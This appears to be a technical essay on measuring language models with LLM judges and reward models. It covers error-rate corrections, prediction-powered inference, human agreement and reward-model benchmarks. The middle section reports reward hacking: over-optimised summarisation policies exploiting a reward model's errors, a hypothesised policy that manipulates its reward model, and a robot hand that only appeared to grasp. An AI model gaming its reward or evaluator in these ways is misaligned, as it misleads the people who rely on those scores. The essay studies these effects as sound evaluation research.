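Dubois and colleagues point out that the same regression can handle other biases if each has its own term. Chatbot Arena does this with human votes and calls it "style control". Its Bradley–Terry regression has a strength for each model, plus terms for the difference between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold phrases. The style-controlled ranking uses only the strengths. Because the judges are people, the adjustment corrects a bias in the human win rate itself.

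### When length is part of quality

One objection to length control is that a longer answer is often better. Someone who asks for a two-week itinerary wants all fourteen days, and an answer that stops after five is incomplete. The regression has one length coefficient per model, so it can't distinguish prompts where extra words help from prompts where they are padding. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many requests have no well-defined expected length. Its experiments also show that length control doesn't fully prevent gaming, since one small model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on how long it was told to make its answers. The paper proposes putting a length limit in the prompt instead, which makes clear what the user wants.

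Supporters can reply that length control measures something narrower than which response is better. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes the evaluator wants to compare the models as if their answers were equally long. There is also some evidence that GPT-4 Turbo overvalued length relative to people, because the adjusted ranking was closer to Chatbot Arena's. This evidence is only suggestive, since the improvement had a p-value of 0.07.

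I think both sides are partly right, but the objection identifies a real flaw in length control. People like longer answers too, and length control removes their preference along with the judge's extra preference for length. To remove only the extra preference, an evaluator needs to know which answers people would have chosen.

### Correcting for the judge's error rates

A list of adjustments also covers only the biases that someone has thought to look for. In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 recent models with two reward models. The rankings from a private one, trained on over five million human preferences, had correlations of 0.85 to 0.87 with Arena's public leaderboards for coding, maths and other specialist subjects. The rankings from a smaller public one had correlations of 0.51, 0.54 and 0.25. No single known bias explains a gap that large. Using several judges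 may not help much either, if they make the same errors. When Gehrmann asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether summaries were faithful to their sources, the two models agreed 89% of the time, while human raters agreed only 73% of the time.

The alternative is to measure the judge's total error against human labels. This takes two numbers. Sensitivity is how often the judge picks the policy's response when human raters prefer it, and specificity is how often the judge picks the opponent's response when raters prefer that. If w is the human win rate and there are no ties, the policy wins in the judge's eyes on two kinds of prompt: those it deserved to win and the judge got right, and those it deserved to lose and the judge got wrong. So:

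observed win rate = w × sensitivity + (1 − w) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose the judge agrees with human raters 75% of the time, whichever model they prefer, and the human win rate is 70%. The observed win rate is then 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 60%. Errors that are equally common in both directions move every win rate towards 50%, but they leave the better model ahead.

Now suppose the judge is right 85% of the time when the policy's response is better and 65% of the time when it is worse, perhaps because the policy writes longer answers. If the two models are equally good, the observed win rate is 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.35, which is also 60%. Both judges are right 75% of the time, so an evaluator who knows only the judge's accuracy can't tell a clearly better model from an equal one. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves more generally that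 a judge that agrees with people at a rate r can be wrong about a win rate by up to 1 − r in either direction, so even a judge with 90% agreement can be off by 10 percentage points.

Solving the equation for w gives the correction:

human win rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first judge this is (0.60 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5 = 70%, and for the second it is (0.60 + 0.65 − 1) / 0.5 = 50%. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that chooses at random.

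In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested the formula on human votes from Chatbot Arena. They used GPT-4.1-mini to judge the win rates of six older models, and estimated its sensitivity and specificity from a random 10% of the votes. Over 100 repetitions, the raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the corrected ones had almost no bias on average. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but they were between 18 and 27 percentage points wide.

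The intervals are wide because the correction divides by J, which magnifies every uncertainty in the estimate. Lee and colleagues therefore asked when it would be better to ignore the judge and average the human labels. For two equally good models and a judge that is equally accurate in both directions, their condition for using the judge is an accuracy of about 85%. Below that, the human labels alone give a more precise answer, even if the judge evaluates unlimited prompts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval's easier comparisons.

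### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the same human labels more efficiently. The evaluator collects judge verdicts on a large number of prompts, and both judge verdicts and human labels on a small random sample. The small sample shows how far the judge's win rate is from the human one, and the evaluator adds that difference to the judge's win rate on the large set:

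estimate = judge's win rate on the large set + (human win rate − judge's win rate on the small set)

Suppose a judge prefers the policy on 60% of 5,000 prompts. Human raters label another 200 prompts and prefer the policy on 104 of them, or 52%. The judge agrees with the raters on 88 of those 104 and disagrees on 34 of the other 96, so it prefers the policy on 122 of the 200, or 61%. On this sample, the judge overstates the win rate by 9 percentage points. Subtracting that bias from the original 60% gives a corrected estimate of 51%.

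This is unbiased, but it can be less precise than the human labels alone if the judge often disagrees with people. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ, chosen to minimise the variance:

estimate = human win rate + λ × (judge's win rate on the large set − judge's win rate on the small set)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 gives one that doesn't use the judge. The best value in the example is about 0.5. The table compares the methods on the same data.

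| Method | Estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60.0% | 0.7 |
| 200 human labels alone | 52.0% | 3.5 |
| Error-rate correction | 50.0% | 6.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 51.0% | 3.5 |
| PPI++ | 51.5% | 3.1 |

Using the judge alone gives by far the smallest standard error, but it is the only method that gives a misleading answer. PPI++ is slightly better than the other methods. The 5,000 judge verdicts add about as much precision as 65 extra human labels would.

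*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into a maximum-likelihood estimate and allows those rates to differ between kinds of output.

### How many human labels a judge can save

The small gain in the example is typical. Dorner and colleagues prove that, when human labels come from a random sample and each verdict is either right or wrong, no unbiased method can beat PPI++. However many judge verdicts are collected, PPI++ can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones.

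They then consider a judge that is no better than the model it evaluates, meaning that its verdicts agree with the truth no more often than the model succeeds at the task. This is usual when the model being evaluated is a new state-of-the-art model. In that case ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels required.

That assumption fits tests with right and wrong answers better than it fits win rates. A policy that beats its opponent 52% of the time doesn't "succeed" less often than a judge with 75% agreement in any useful sense. But the general ceiling still applies. For two equal models and a judge with the same accuracy in both directions, ρ is twice the accuracy minus 1:

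| Judge's accuracy | Value of 100 human labels, at most |
|---|---|
| 70% | 119 |
| 75% | 133 |
| 80% | 156 |
| 85% | 196 |
| 90% | 278 |

The experiments support the theory. When GPT-4 judged six models on MT-Bench, the gain approached a factor of two for some models but never reached it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the gain was usually well below two, and it exceeded two only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of firm verdicts helped a little.

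Dorner and colleagues also show why a judge's raw verdicts are especially misleading for frontier models. If a judge marks a multiple-choice test using its own answers as the key, a model loses a mark whenever it correctly answers a question the judge got wrong. If several models get every question right that the judge does, and differ only in how many of its mistakes they correct, the judge ranks them in reverse order of accuracy.

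The limit doesn't apply to tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or to specialised judges trained on plenty of data. Evaluators can also gain something by using a better method than random sampling to choose what humans label.

### When the error rates don't carry over

All these corrections assume that the judge makes the same errors on the responses being evaluated as on the responses that people labelled. Prediction-powered inference meets this assumption if people label a random sample of the policy's own responses, but each new policy then needs new labels. Lee and colleagues show that the error-rate correction remains valid when the labelled set has a different win rate from the set being evaluated, so an evaluator could in principle measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and use them for every model. This works only if those two rates are the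 same for every model.

A judge's error rates often differ between policies, since a judge that overrates long answers will make different errors on a verbose model than on a terse one. Suppose the judge correctly identifies 85% of one policy's wins and 65% of its losses, and an evaluator uses these rates to correct the win rate of a second policy, for which both true rates are 75%. If the second policy is exactly as good as its opponent, the judge gives it a 50% win rate, which is correct. The correction changes this to (0.50 + 0.65 − 1) / 0.5, or 30%.

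Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found errors of this size in real data. The paper compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points better. It appeared 12.7 points worse in the raw verdicts and 33 points worse after the correction with shared error rates, and the confidence interval for the corrected estimate excluded zero. The judge was close to guessing on Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) but did better on Qwen's (J = 0.38).

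Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the confident mistake, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ with separate labels got the direction right but overestimated the gap, at 14.9 points. On maths questions, where the models were almost equal, the shared correction again favoured Qwen with apparent confidence. The models' difference in J was not statistically significant there, so checking it beforehand would not have given a clear warning.

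Fiedler recommends that anyone who publishes a judged result state whether it is corrected, how many human labels the correction used, and whether those labels came from each model or from a shared set. He also recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals. If J is low or differs between models, he advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for a correction that gives a better answer.

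Even careful measurements of this kind can go out of date if developers then train the policy on that judge's scores.

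## The case that a judge stops measuring once it is optimised against

A policy trained on a judge's scores learns to write more of whatever the judge overrates, so earlier measurements of the judge's errors become outdated. The best-known early demonstration is the summarisation experiments by Stiennon and colleagues.

### What happened to the Reddit summaries

The policies had to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. More than half of the 123,169 posts came from a forum about relationships. Labellers judged how well each summary would inform someone who couldn't read the post.

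Training on feedback helped. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries beat the human-written ones 61% of the time, and a 6.7-billion-parameter policy did better. These policies also wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length, with a regression like the one AlpacaEval's developers used later, lowered the win rates by about 5 percentage points and left the larger policy at about 65%. Labellers gave 45% of the larger policy's summaries full marks for overall quality, compared with 23% of the human-written ones.

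The researchers then tested what happens when optimisation goes further. They used an earlier version of the reward model to train a series of policies, with weaker and weaker penalties for diverging from the starting policy. A penalty coefficient of 0.10 produced a divergence of 3.8 nats, 0.07 produced 9.4 and 0.05 produced 19. The most heavily optimised policy reached about 250 nats. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

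Light optimisation against the reward model raised the human win rate. With more optimisation, the win rate fell further below what the reward model predicted. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference, so people liked the summaries from higher-scoring policies less.

The policy at 250 nats wrote strange summaries. For a post by a 28-year-old who wants to learn gymnastics, the summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" The policy used almost the same template for posts about a broken fridge and a secretive girlfriend. In many of the summaries, something is "negatively effecting" the writer's life, and several end with "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still give the rough gist of each post.

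Over-optimisation is not specific to learned judges. It also affects ROUGE, an older metric based on word overlap. The researchers generated up to 2,048 summaries of a post and kept the one that either a reward model or ROUGE scored highest. Human preference peaked sooner with ROUGE than with the reward models, and at a much lower level.

A drop in a judge's agreement with people after training is weaker evidence. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers on 70% of pairs of summaries from a model that had only learned to imitate human-written ones, but on only 62% of pairs from the policy trained on feedback. But the labellers' agreement with each other also fell, from 71% to 60%. Much of the reward model's decline is probably because the summaries were harder to compare.

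### Why a judge can't evaluate its own selections

Suppose a judge selects the best of 16 responses from the starting policy, and an evaluator then uses the same judge to compare it with one more response from that policy. All 17 responses come from the same distribution, so if no scores tie, each is equally likely to have the highest score. The selected response loses only when the extra one scores highest, which happens one time in 17. For any n:

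judged win rate of best-of-n = n / (n + 1)

This win rate is 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) also gives this argument, which doesn't depend on the quality of the responses. A judge that scored responses at random would report a win rate of 94% for best-of-16, although the true win rate would be 50%. An evaluator can calculate the result before running the comparison, so it provides no evidence about quality.

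The formula for the divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, doesn't depend on quality either. Gui and colleagues prove that both formulas are exact if the responses form a continuous range and no two share a score. Real language models can write the same response twice, which produces a tie. Beirami and colleagues show that both formulas are then upper bounds, with each tie counting as half a win. If no response has a probability above δ, the true win rate is at most (n − 1)δ/2 below its bound, and the true divergence is at most 2n(n − 1)δ below its bound. With n = 16 and δ = 1/10,000, these maximum gaps are less than 0.1 percentage points and about 0.05 nats.

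The bounds can be far off when a prompt has few possible responses, as with a request for the capital of France. If a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, best-of-n almost always returns the higher-scoring one once n is large. The opponent gives the same answer half the time, so the judged win rate levels off at 75%. The divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, although the formula for it grows without limit as n increases.

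Reinforcement learning has a similar ceiling. Gui and colleagues calculate the highest judged win rate any policy can reach at a given divergence from the starting policy, and best-of-n comes within one percentage point of it. At a divergence of 1.8 nats, the ceiling is about 94%, whatever the judge's accuracy. A trained policy may fall short of the ceiling, so its judged win rate gives some information, but mainly about how well training found responses the judge scores highly.

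These results apply when the opponent is the starting policy. Against an unrelated model, the judged win rate also depends on how good the starting policy was, but selecting responses with the judge still inflates that win rate.

### An illustration with a 75% accurate judge

Most judges are much better than random numbers, so optimising against them should produce some real improvement. A simple illustration shows how much. Suppose that the quality of the starting policy's responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution, and that the judge's score is the quality plus an independent, normally distributed error. If ρ is the correlation between score and quality, then:

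pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

An accuracy of 75% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.71, which means the errors vary as much as the quality does. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The quality of the selected response is on average 0.71 times that, or 1.25 standard deviations above the mean.

To find the true win rate, let M be the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The selected response has an average quality of ρM and a remaining variance of 1 − ρ², while its opponent has an average quality of 0 and a variance of 1. Therefore:

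true win rate = average of Φ(ρM / √(2 − ρ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the average is over the possible values of M. The table gives the results for three judges.

| n | Judged win rate | True, random judge | True, 65% accurate | True, 75% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 50% | 63% | 71% |
| 16 | 94% | 50% | 72% | 83% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 80% | 92% |

All three judges give the same win rate, but the true rates are very different. Even the best judge overstates the win rate of best-of-16 by 11 percentage points, although its errors don't favour any style or model. The highest-scoring of 16 responses is likely to be one the judge overrated.

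### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The general principle is Goodhart's law, now usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four effects, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies these to reward models.

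The regressional effect occurs because selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best. The judges in the table show only this effect, which is the easiest one to handle. If an evaluator knows how noisy the judge is, they can lower their estimate of the gain to match, and choosing the highest-scoring response is still the best policy.

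The extremal effect occurs when optimisation pushes responses into a region where the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds. If longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, the reward model may learn that length is always good, and a policy trained on it will keep adding words after they stop helping. Gao and colleagues report seeing optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. *Embedded Agency* compares the regressional effect to interpolation and the extremal effect to extrapolation. Extrapolation errors are harder to anticipate because behaviour may change sharply outside the familiar range.

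The causal effect occurs when a feature accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. Stiennon and colleagues' reward models may show this effect. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where the posters weren't asking for advice. The smaller reward model scored the altered summary higher 66% of the time, and the larger one did so 26% of the time. Much of the training data came from forums where people do ask for advice, so the question would often have belonged in a good summary. This may also explain why several of the over-optimised summaries end with a plea for help.

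The adversarial effect occurs when an agent with different goals exploits the measure. Here, that agent would be a policy that actively manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues considered their GPT-3 models too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for more capable models.

### Why noise alone doesn't explain the decline

With normally distributed quality and an independent, normally distributed error, Gao and colleagues show that the expected quality of a response with score s is:

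expected quality = mean quality + (s − mean score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

The last fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. For the 75% accurate judge it is one half, so each extra point of score brings half a point of quality. For a very noisy judge it is close to zero, but it can't be negative, so under these assumptions the regressional effect makes the gain in quality smaller than the gain in score but never turns it into a loss.

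That prediction doesn't fit the summarisation results, where the human win rate fell as the score rose. It also doesn't fit the experiments by Gao and colleagues, who used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. As they optimised against smaller reward models, the gold model's score rose and later fell. Either the errors weren't distributed as the formula assumes, or another effect was involved.

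The shape of a judge's error distribution can greatly affect the result of optimisation. Suppose a judge scores quality perfectly, except that it adds an enormous bonus to a random 1% of responses. Its pairwise accuracy is 99%, because it errs only when exactly one of the two responses has the bonus and that response is the worse one. The true win rate is 79% with best-of-4 and 88% with best-of-16. With best-of-100, there is a 63% chance that at least one response has the bonus and is chosen over all those without it, and the true win rate falls to 73%. The extra optimisation makes the policy worse even though the judge's errors are unrelated to quality. The 75% accurate judge in the table reaches 92% with best-of-100.

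*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome of optimisation depends on how often very large errors occur (the tail of the error distribution). It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Long-tailed errors make Goodhart's law more likely to apply. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to errors that aren't independent of the true goal.

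Gao and colleagues expected the extremal effect to be the main cause of the decline in their experiments, because optimisation moves responses away from the data the reward model was trained on. This is plausible, and the summaries at 250 nats look nothing like ordinary Reddit summaries. But the researchers inferred the cause from the shape of the curves and didn't test it separately. A judge that makes rare, very large errors on ordinary responses could produce a similar decline.

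The cause matters when correcting the judged win rate. An evaluator can estimate ordinary noise from human labels on the starting policy's responses and allow for it. But the evaluator can learn little from those labels about errors that appear only in text the starting policy almost never produces.

### How much optimisation still helps

Developers can reply that all this concerns excessive optimisation, and that moderate optimisation works. The summarisation experiments support them. The final policies were about 18 nats from the starting policy for the smaller model and 14 for the larger one, and people preferred these policies' summaries to human-written ones. This gain was measured independently of the reward model's scores, and most of it remained after correcting for length.

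This reply is correct, but optimisation can improve the responses without the judge being able to measure the improvement. In the table, selecting from 16 responses with the 75% accurate judge raises the true win rate from 50% to 83%. The judged win rate is 94%, and it would have been 94% even if the responses had not improved. A developer can therefore have good reasons to optimise against a judge and still need other evidence of how much it helped.

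Some of the evidence for moderate optimisation has this weakness. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-n with n below 1,000 offers very good trade-offs between win rate and divergence, but they measure win rate with the same judge that selects the responses. Their result therefore shows that best-of-n raises that judge's scores efficiently, but not that people would like the responses more.

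It is also hard to say in advance how much optimisation is moderate. Divergence from the starting policy is a poor guide across methods, because a limit in nats that suits one method may be far too strict or too lax for another. Even best-of-2,048 moves a policy at most 6.6 nats, less than half as far as either of the final summarisation policies moved. Stiennon and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning produced summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, although reinforcement learning had moved the policy further.

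The final summarisation policies used a newer reward model than the over-optimisation experiment did, and the newer model's training data included labels on summaries from policies optimised against the earlier one. An amount of optimisation that is safe for one reward model may therefore be unsafe for another, and the training judge's own win rate doesn't show where the limit is.

Human labels on the optimised policy's responses are a better check, but they can have a milder form of the same problem. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiments leave out the difference between what labellers choose and what people want. They cite an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

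## How far do reward models agree with human raters?

People often disagree about which of two responses is better, so no judge can agree with all of them. A judge that matches human choices 70% of the time could be excellent or poor, depending on how often people agree with each other.

### How often people agree with each other

For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, more often on law and science than on arts and daily life. In *AttuneBench* (2026), which tests emotional intelligence in conversation, three raters agreed on only 57.6% of pairs on average, and two of them agreed 49.1% of the time. *TaP* (2025) reports human agreement of nearly 80% on 300 pairs. The labellers who compared Reddit summaries for Stiennon and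 colleagues agreed 60% to 71% of the time.

Two people who choose at random also agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If each response is equally likely to win, chance agreement is 50%, so the research experts' 71.4% agreement gives a kappa of 0.43 and the AttuneBench raters' 57.6% gives 0.15. The experts' agreement beyond chance was therefore nearly three times that of the AttuneBench raters, although the raw figures differ by only 14 percentage points.

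Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when remembered preferences should influence an answer, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test materials. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. Anyone who accepts 199 pairs will agree that often with someone who accepts all 200, so chance agreement is also 99.5% and kappa is 0. On a different question, where both answers were common, the annotators agreed 99.25% of the time and kappa was 0.985.

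There were too few rejections to find out whether the annotators would reject the same pairs, so a kappa of 0 doesn't show that they were careless. The same problem affects judges. If one model wins 90% of human comparisons against another, a judge that always picks that model's response agrees with the human raters 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

### Disagreement and error

Two raters can disagree because they want different things or because one of them chose carelessly. Asking the same person twice helps to separate these causes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one response in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons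 (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

If each person has a settled preference on every pair and reports it correctly with probability q, they give the same answer twice with probability q² + (1 − q)². Self-agreement of 68% corresponds to a q of 80%, so a judge that knew everyone's settled preferences would match only 80% of their recorded choices. This estimate is rough because it is based on ten people, some of whom may have changed their answer to "about the same".

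Collecting more votes on each pair of responses reduces error, since careless votes tend to cancel out. Real disagreement between raters remains, but more votes give a more precise measure of it.

### Why human agreement is not a strict ceiling

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose that on every pair a share p of people prefer the more popular response. Two random people then agree p² + (1 − p)² of the time, while a judge that always picks the more popular response agrees with a random person p of the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* calls the experts' 71.4% agreement with each other a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels. Under the assumption above, 71.4% corresponds to a p of 83%, so this judge would agree with a random person 83% of the time and with the majority vote of three people about 92% of the time.

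The accuracy ceiling is as low as 71.4% only if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others. Three votes per pair can't show whether this is so, because other patterns of disagreement could produce the same share of unanimous verdicts. The paper's model reached 65.7% accuracy, so it may have more room to improve than the paper suggests.

In *TaP*, language models agreed with human annotators on up to 90% of pairs, more often than the annotators agreed with each other. A judge can do this by predicting the choice most annotators would make and avoiding the mistakes that individual annotators make.

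### What one score can represent

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 votes on each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. On some pairs the votes were spread almost evenly over all the options. The researchers then compared the average human ratings with the scores of six reward models and four prompted judges. The correlation was substantially lower on pairs where people disagreed, and on pairs they considered similar in quality. Jiang and colleagues conclude that judges are poorly calibrated on such responses. Part of the drop is unavoidable, because even a good judge's scores will correlate less with human ratings when the responses barely differ.

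A scalar reward model is also limited because it predicts the same preference for everyone, so its score doesn't distinguish disagreement between users from a slight preference that they all share. If 60% of users want a short answer and 40% want a detailed one, a well-trained model scores the short answer about 0.4 points higher, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 60% preference. The gap would be the same if every user leaned slightly towards the short answer and picked it 60% of the time. A developer could help the first group a great deal by finding out who wants what, but would gain little from doing so with the second.

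*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well judges do when the better response depends on who is asking. It uses 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society from a dataset that also records what each asker wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met those criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. Human annotators rated the first kind 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the asker's criteria and the second kind 1.4 to 1.5. The two kinds were much closer in helpfulness, at 4.9 to 5.0 for the first and 4.3 to 4.6 for the second.

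The judges received the question and the two responses but no information about the person. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 72% to 76% accuracy depending on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 67% to 74%, and an 8-billion-parameter scalar model from the Skywork series reached 67% to 72%. When Gemini 3 Flash also received the person's criteria, it picked the right response 98% to 99% of the time. This test was easy because the same model had written the responses to fit those criteria, but the result shows that the pairs are clear to a judge that has the criteria.

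Judges scored well above 50% without that information. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal criteria and general good practice. The difference in helpfulness probably contributed too. Adding the person's past questions to the prompt made the reward models less accurate. They did better when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of criteria.

Unlike *Personalized RewardBench*, whose labels come from written criteria, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses labels from the users themselves. On the 291 pairs with a strong preference, a prompted judge predicted the user's choice 59.6% of the time, and existing Skywork reward models averaged 58.8%. These judges had the user's personal information but picked the personalised response much more often than users did, so having the information evidently wasn't enough to predict whether a user wanted it in the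 answer. A small model trained on other participants' choices was right 72.8% of the time.

### Accuracy against real votes

In *DualEval*, Li and colleagues checked how well two reward models predicted the votes of ordinary users visiting Arena. They used only pairs where the voter had picked a winner. One model is the public Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and the other is a proprietary model built at Arena. The table adds 95% confidence intervals calculated from the sample sizes.

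| Prompts | Pairs | Public model | Proprietary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 376 | 60% (55–65%) | 74% (70–79%) |
| Coding | 195 | 57% (50–64%) | 74% (68–80%) |
| Specialist knowledge | 200 | 66% (59–72%) | 72% (65–78%) |
| Maths | 120 | 71% (63–79%) | 88% (82–93%) |

The public model did barely better than chance on coding. Both models did best on maths, perhaps because voters agree more when there is a right answer, but the paper doesn't report how often voters agreed. The proprietary model's training on human preferences probably helped, especially if many of those preferences came from Arena visitors.

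The difference between 60% and 74% greatly affects rankings. On everyday requests, the two reward models' rankings of the same 18 language models had a correlation of only 0.25.

### Benchmarks with preference labels and correctness labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a much higher score for the same public model, 93.7% on RewardBench, the best-known benchmark for reward models. That score and the 60% for everyday requests measure different things. An Arena vote is a preference label, which records what a person chose. Many benchmarks use correctness labels, which record which response is right according to a known answer, a code test or an error the designers inserted.

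RewardBench covers chat, reasoning and safety. In some of its pairs, the rejected response comes from a smaller model, so the better response is often easy to spot.

RM-Bench pairs a correct response with one that contains a subtle error, and writes each in plainer and more elaborate styles. The correct response is the more elaborate one in easy pairs, the styles match in normal pairs, and the wrong response is the more elaborate one in hard pairs. A judge that relies on style does well on easy pairs and badly on hard ones.

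JudgeBench uses difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. Each pair of responses contains a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, so a judge cannot pick the correct one by recognising the stronger model.

The Skywork team compiled the results in the table. The last column comes from the human-preference part of another benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. INF-ORM and the two Skywork models are scalar, J1 is a generative judge trained for the task, and the other two are general-purpose language models from 2024.

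| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 73.1% | 59.8% | 67.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 74.5% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| J1-Llama-70B | 93.3% | 82.7% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1% | 75.4% | 70.2% | 64.2% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7% | 82.6% | 73.4% | 70.6% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.8% | 96.0% | 83.4% | 79.8% |

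INF-ORM beats GPT-4o by 8 percentage points on RewardBench and 10 on JudgeBench, but GPT-4o predicts human preferences better. A developer who chose between them by RewardBench score would pick the worse one for estimating a human win rate.

To pick the correct answer to a hard question, a judge usually has to work out the answer or find the flaw in the wrong one. GPT-4o picked the correct answer on 75% of JudgeBench's maths questions but on only 50.6% of its knowledge questions, no better than guessing. Reasoning for longer can't supply a fact that the judge never learned, though it can expose a mistake in a program. When OpenAI's o3-mini moved from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy rose from 69% to 90% on reasoning questions and from 83% to 100% on coding, but only from 63% to 68% on knowledge. The strongest Skywork model got 80% on knowledge and 86% on coding.

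To predict votes, a judge has to match people's preferences, including the mistaken ones. A voter who doesn't check a calculation may prefer a confident wrong answer, and a judge that detects the error and picks the other answer is then counted as wrong. Many chat requests also have no correct answer, so skill at finding errors doesn't help predict those votes.

A reward model's average score on RM-Bench can hide poor performance on hard pairs. Skywork's older 27-billion-parameter model averages 67.6%, but it scores 89% on easy pairs, 72% on normal ones and 42% on hard ones, which is worse than choosing at random. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a model a third of the size on the same preference data and got almost identical scores of 88%, 71% and 42%. The best model in the newer Skywork series scores 98%, 97% and 94%, so better training data can largely fix this weakness.

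A reward model can also score high on a benchmark because its training data overlaps with the test. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), Skywork's developers removed 4,957 pairs from an earlier training set because the pairs overlapped with RewardBench prompts. Developers are less likely to train on unpublished Arena votes by accident.

Comparisons between scalar and generative judges also depend on the subject. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) compared a Skywork scalar model with a generative judge that applies written criteria. The scalar model averaged 90.3% across three benchmarks, against 87.2% for the generative judge. Its lead was larger on RewardBench's safety questions, 95.7% against 82.8%, which the paper attributes to a dedicated set of safety preferences in the model's training. But on questions that test precise instructions, the generative judge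 scored 81.9%, against 64.1% for the scalar model. Written criteria suit such questions because the judge can check each instruction separately.

### Creative writing and other languages

WritingPreferenceBench pairs creative texts of similar length that contain no factual or grammatical errors, so they lack most of the cues that correctness benchmarks provide. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), eleven professional evaluators trained for eight hours and then scored texts for creativity, style and emotional resonance. A pair stayed in the benchmark only if at least two of three evaluators agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least one point.

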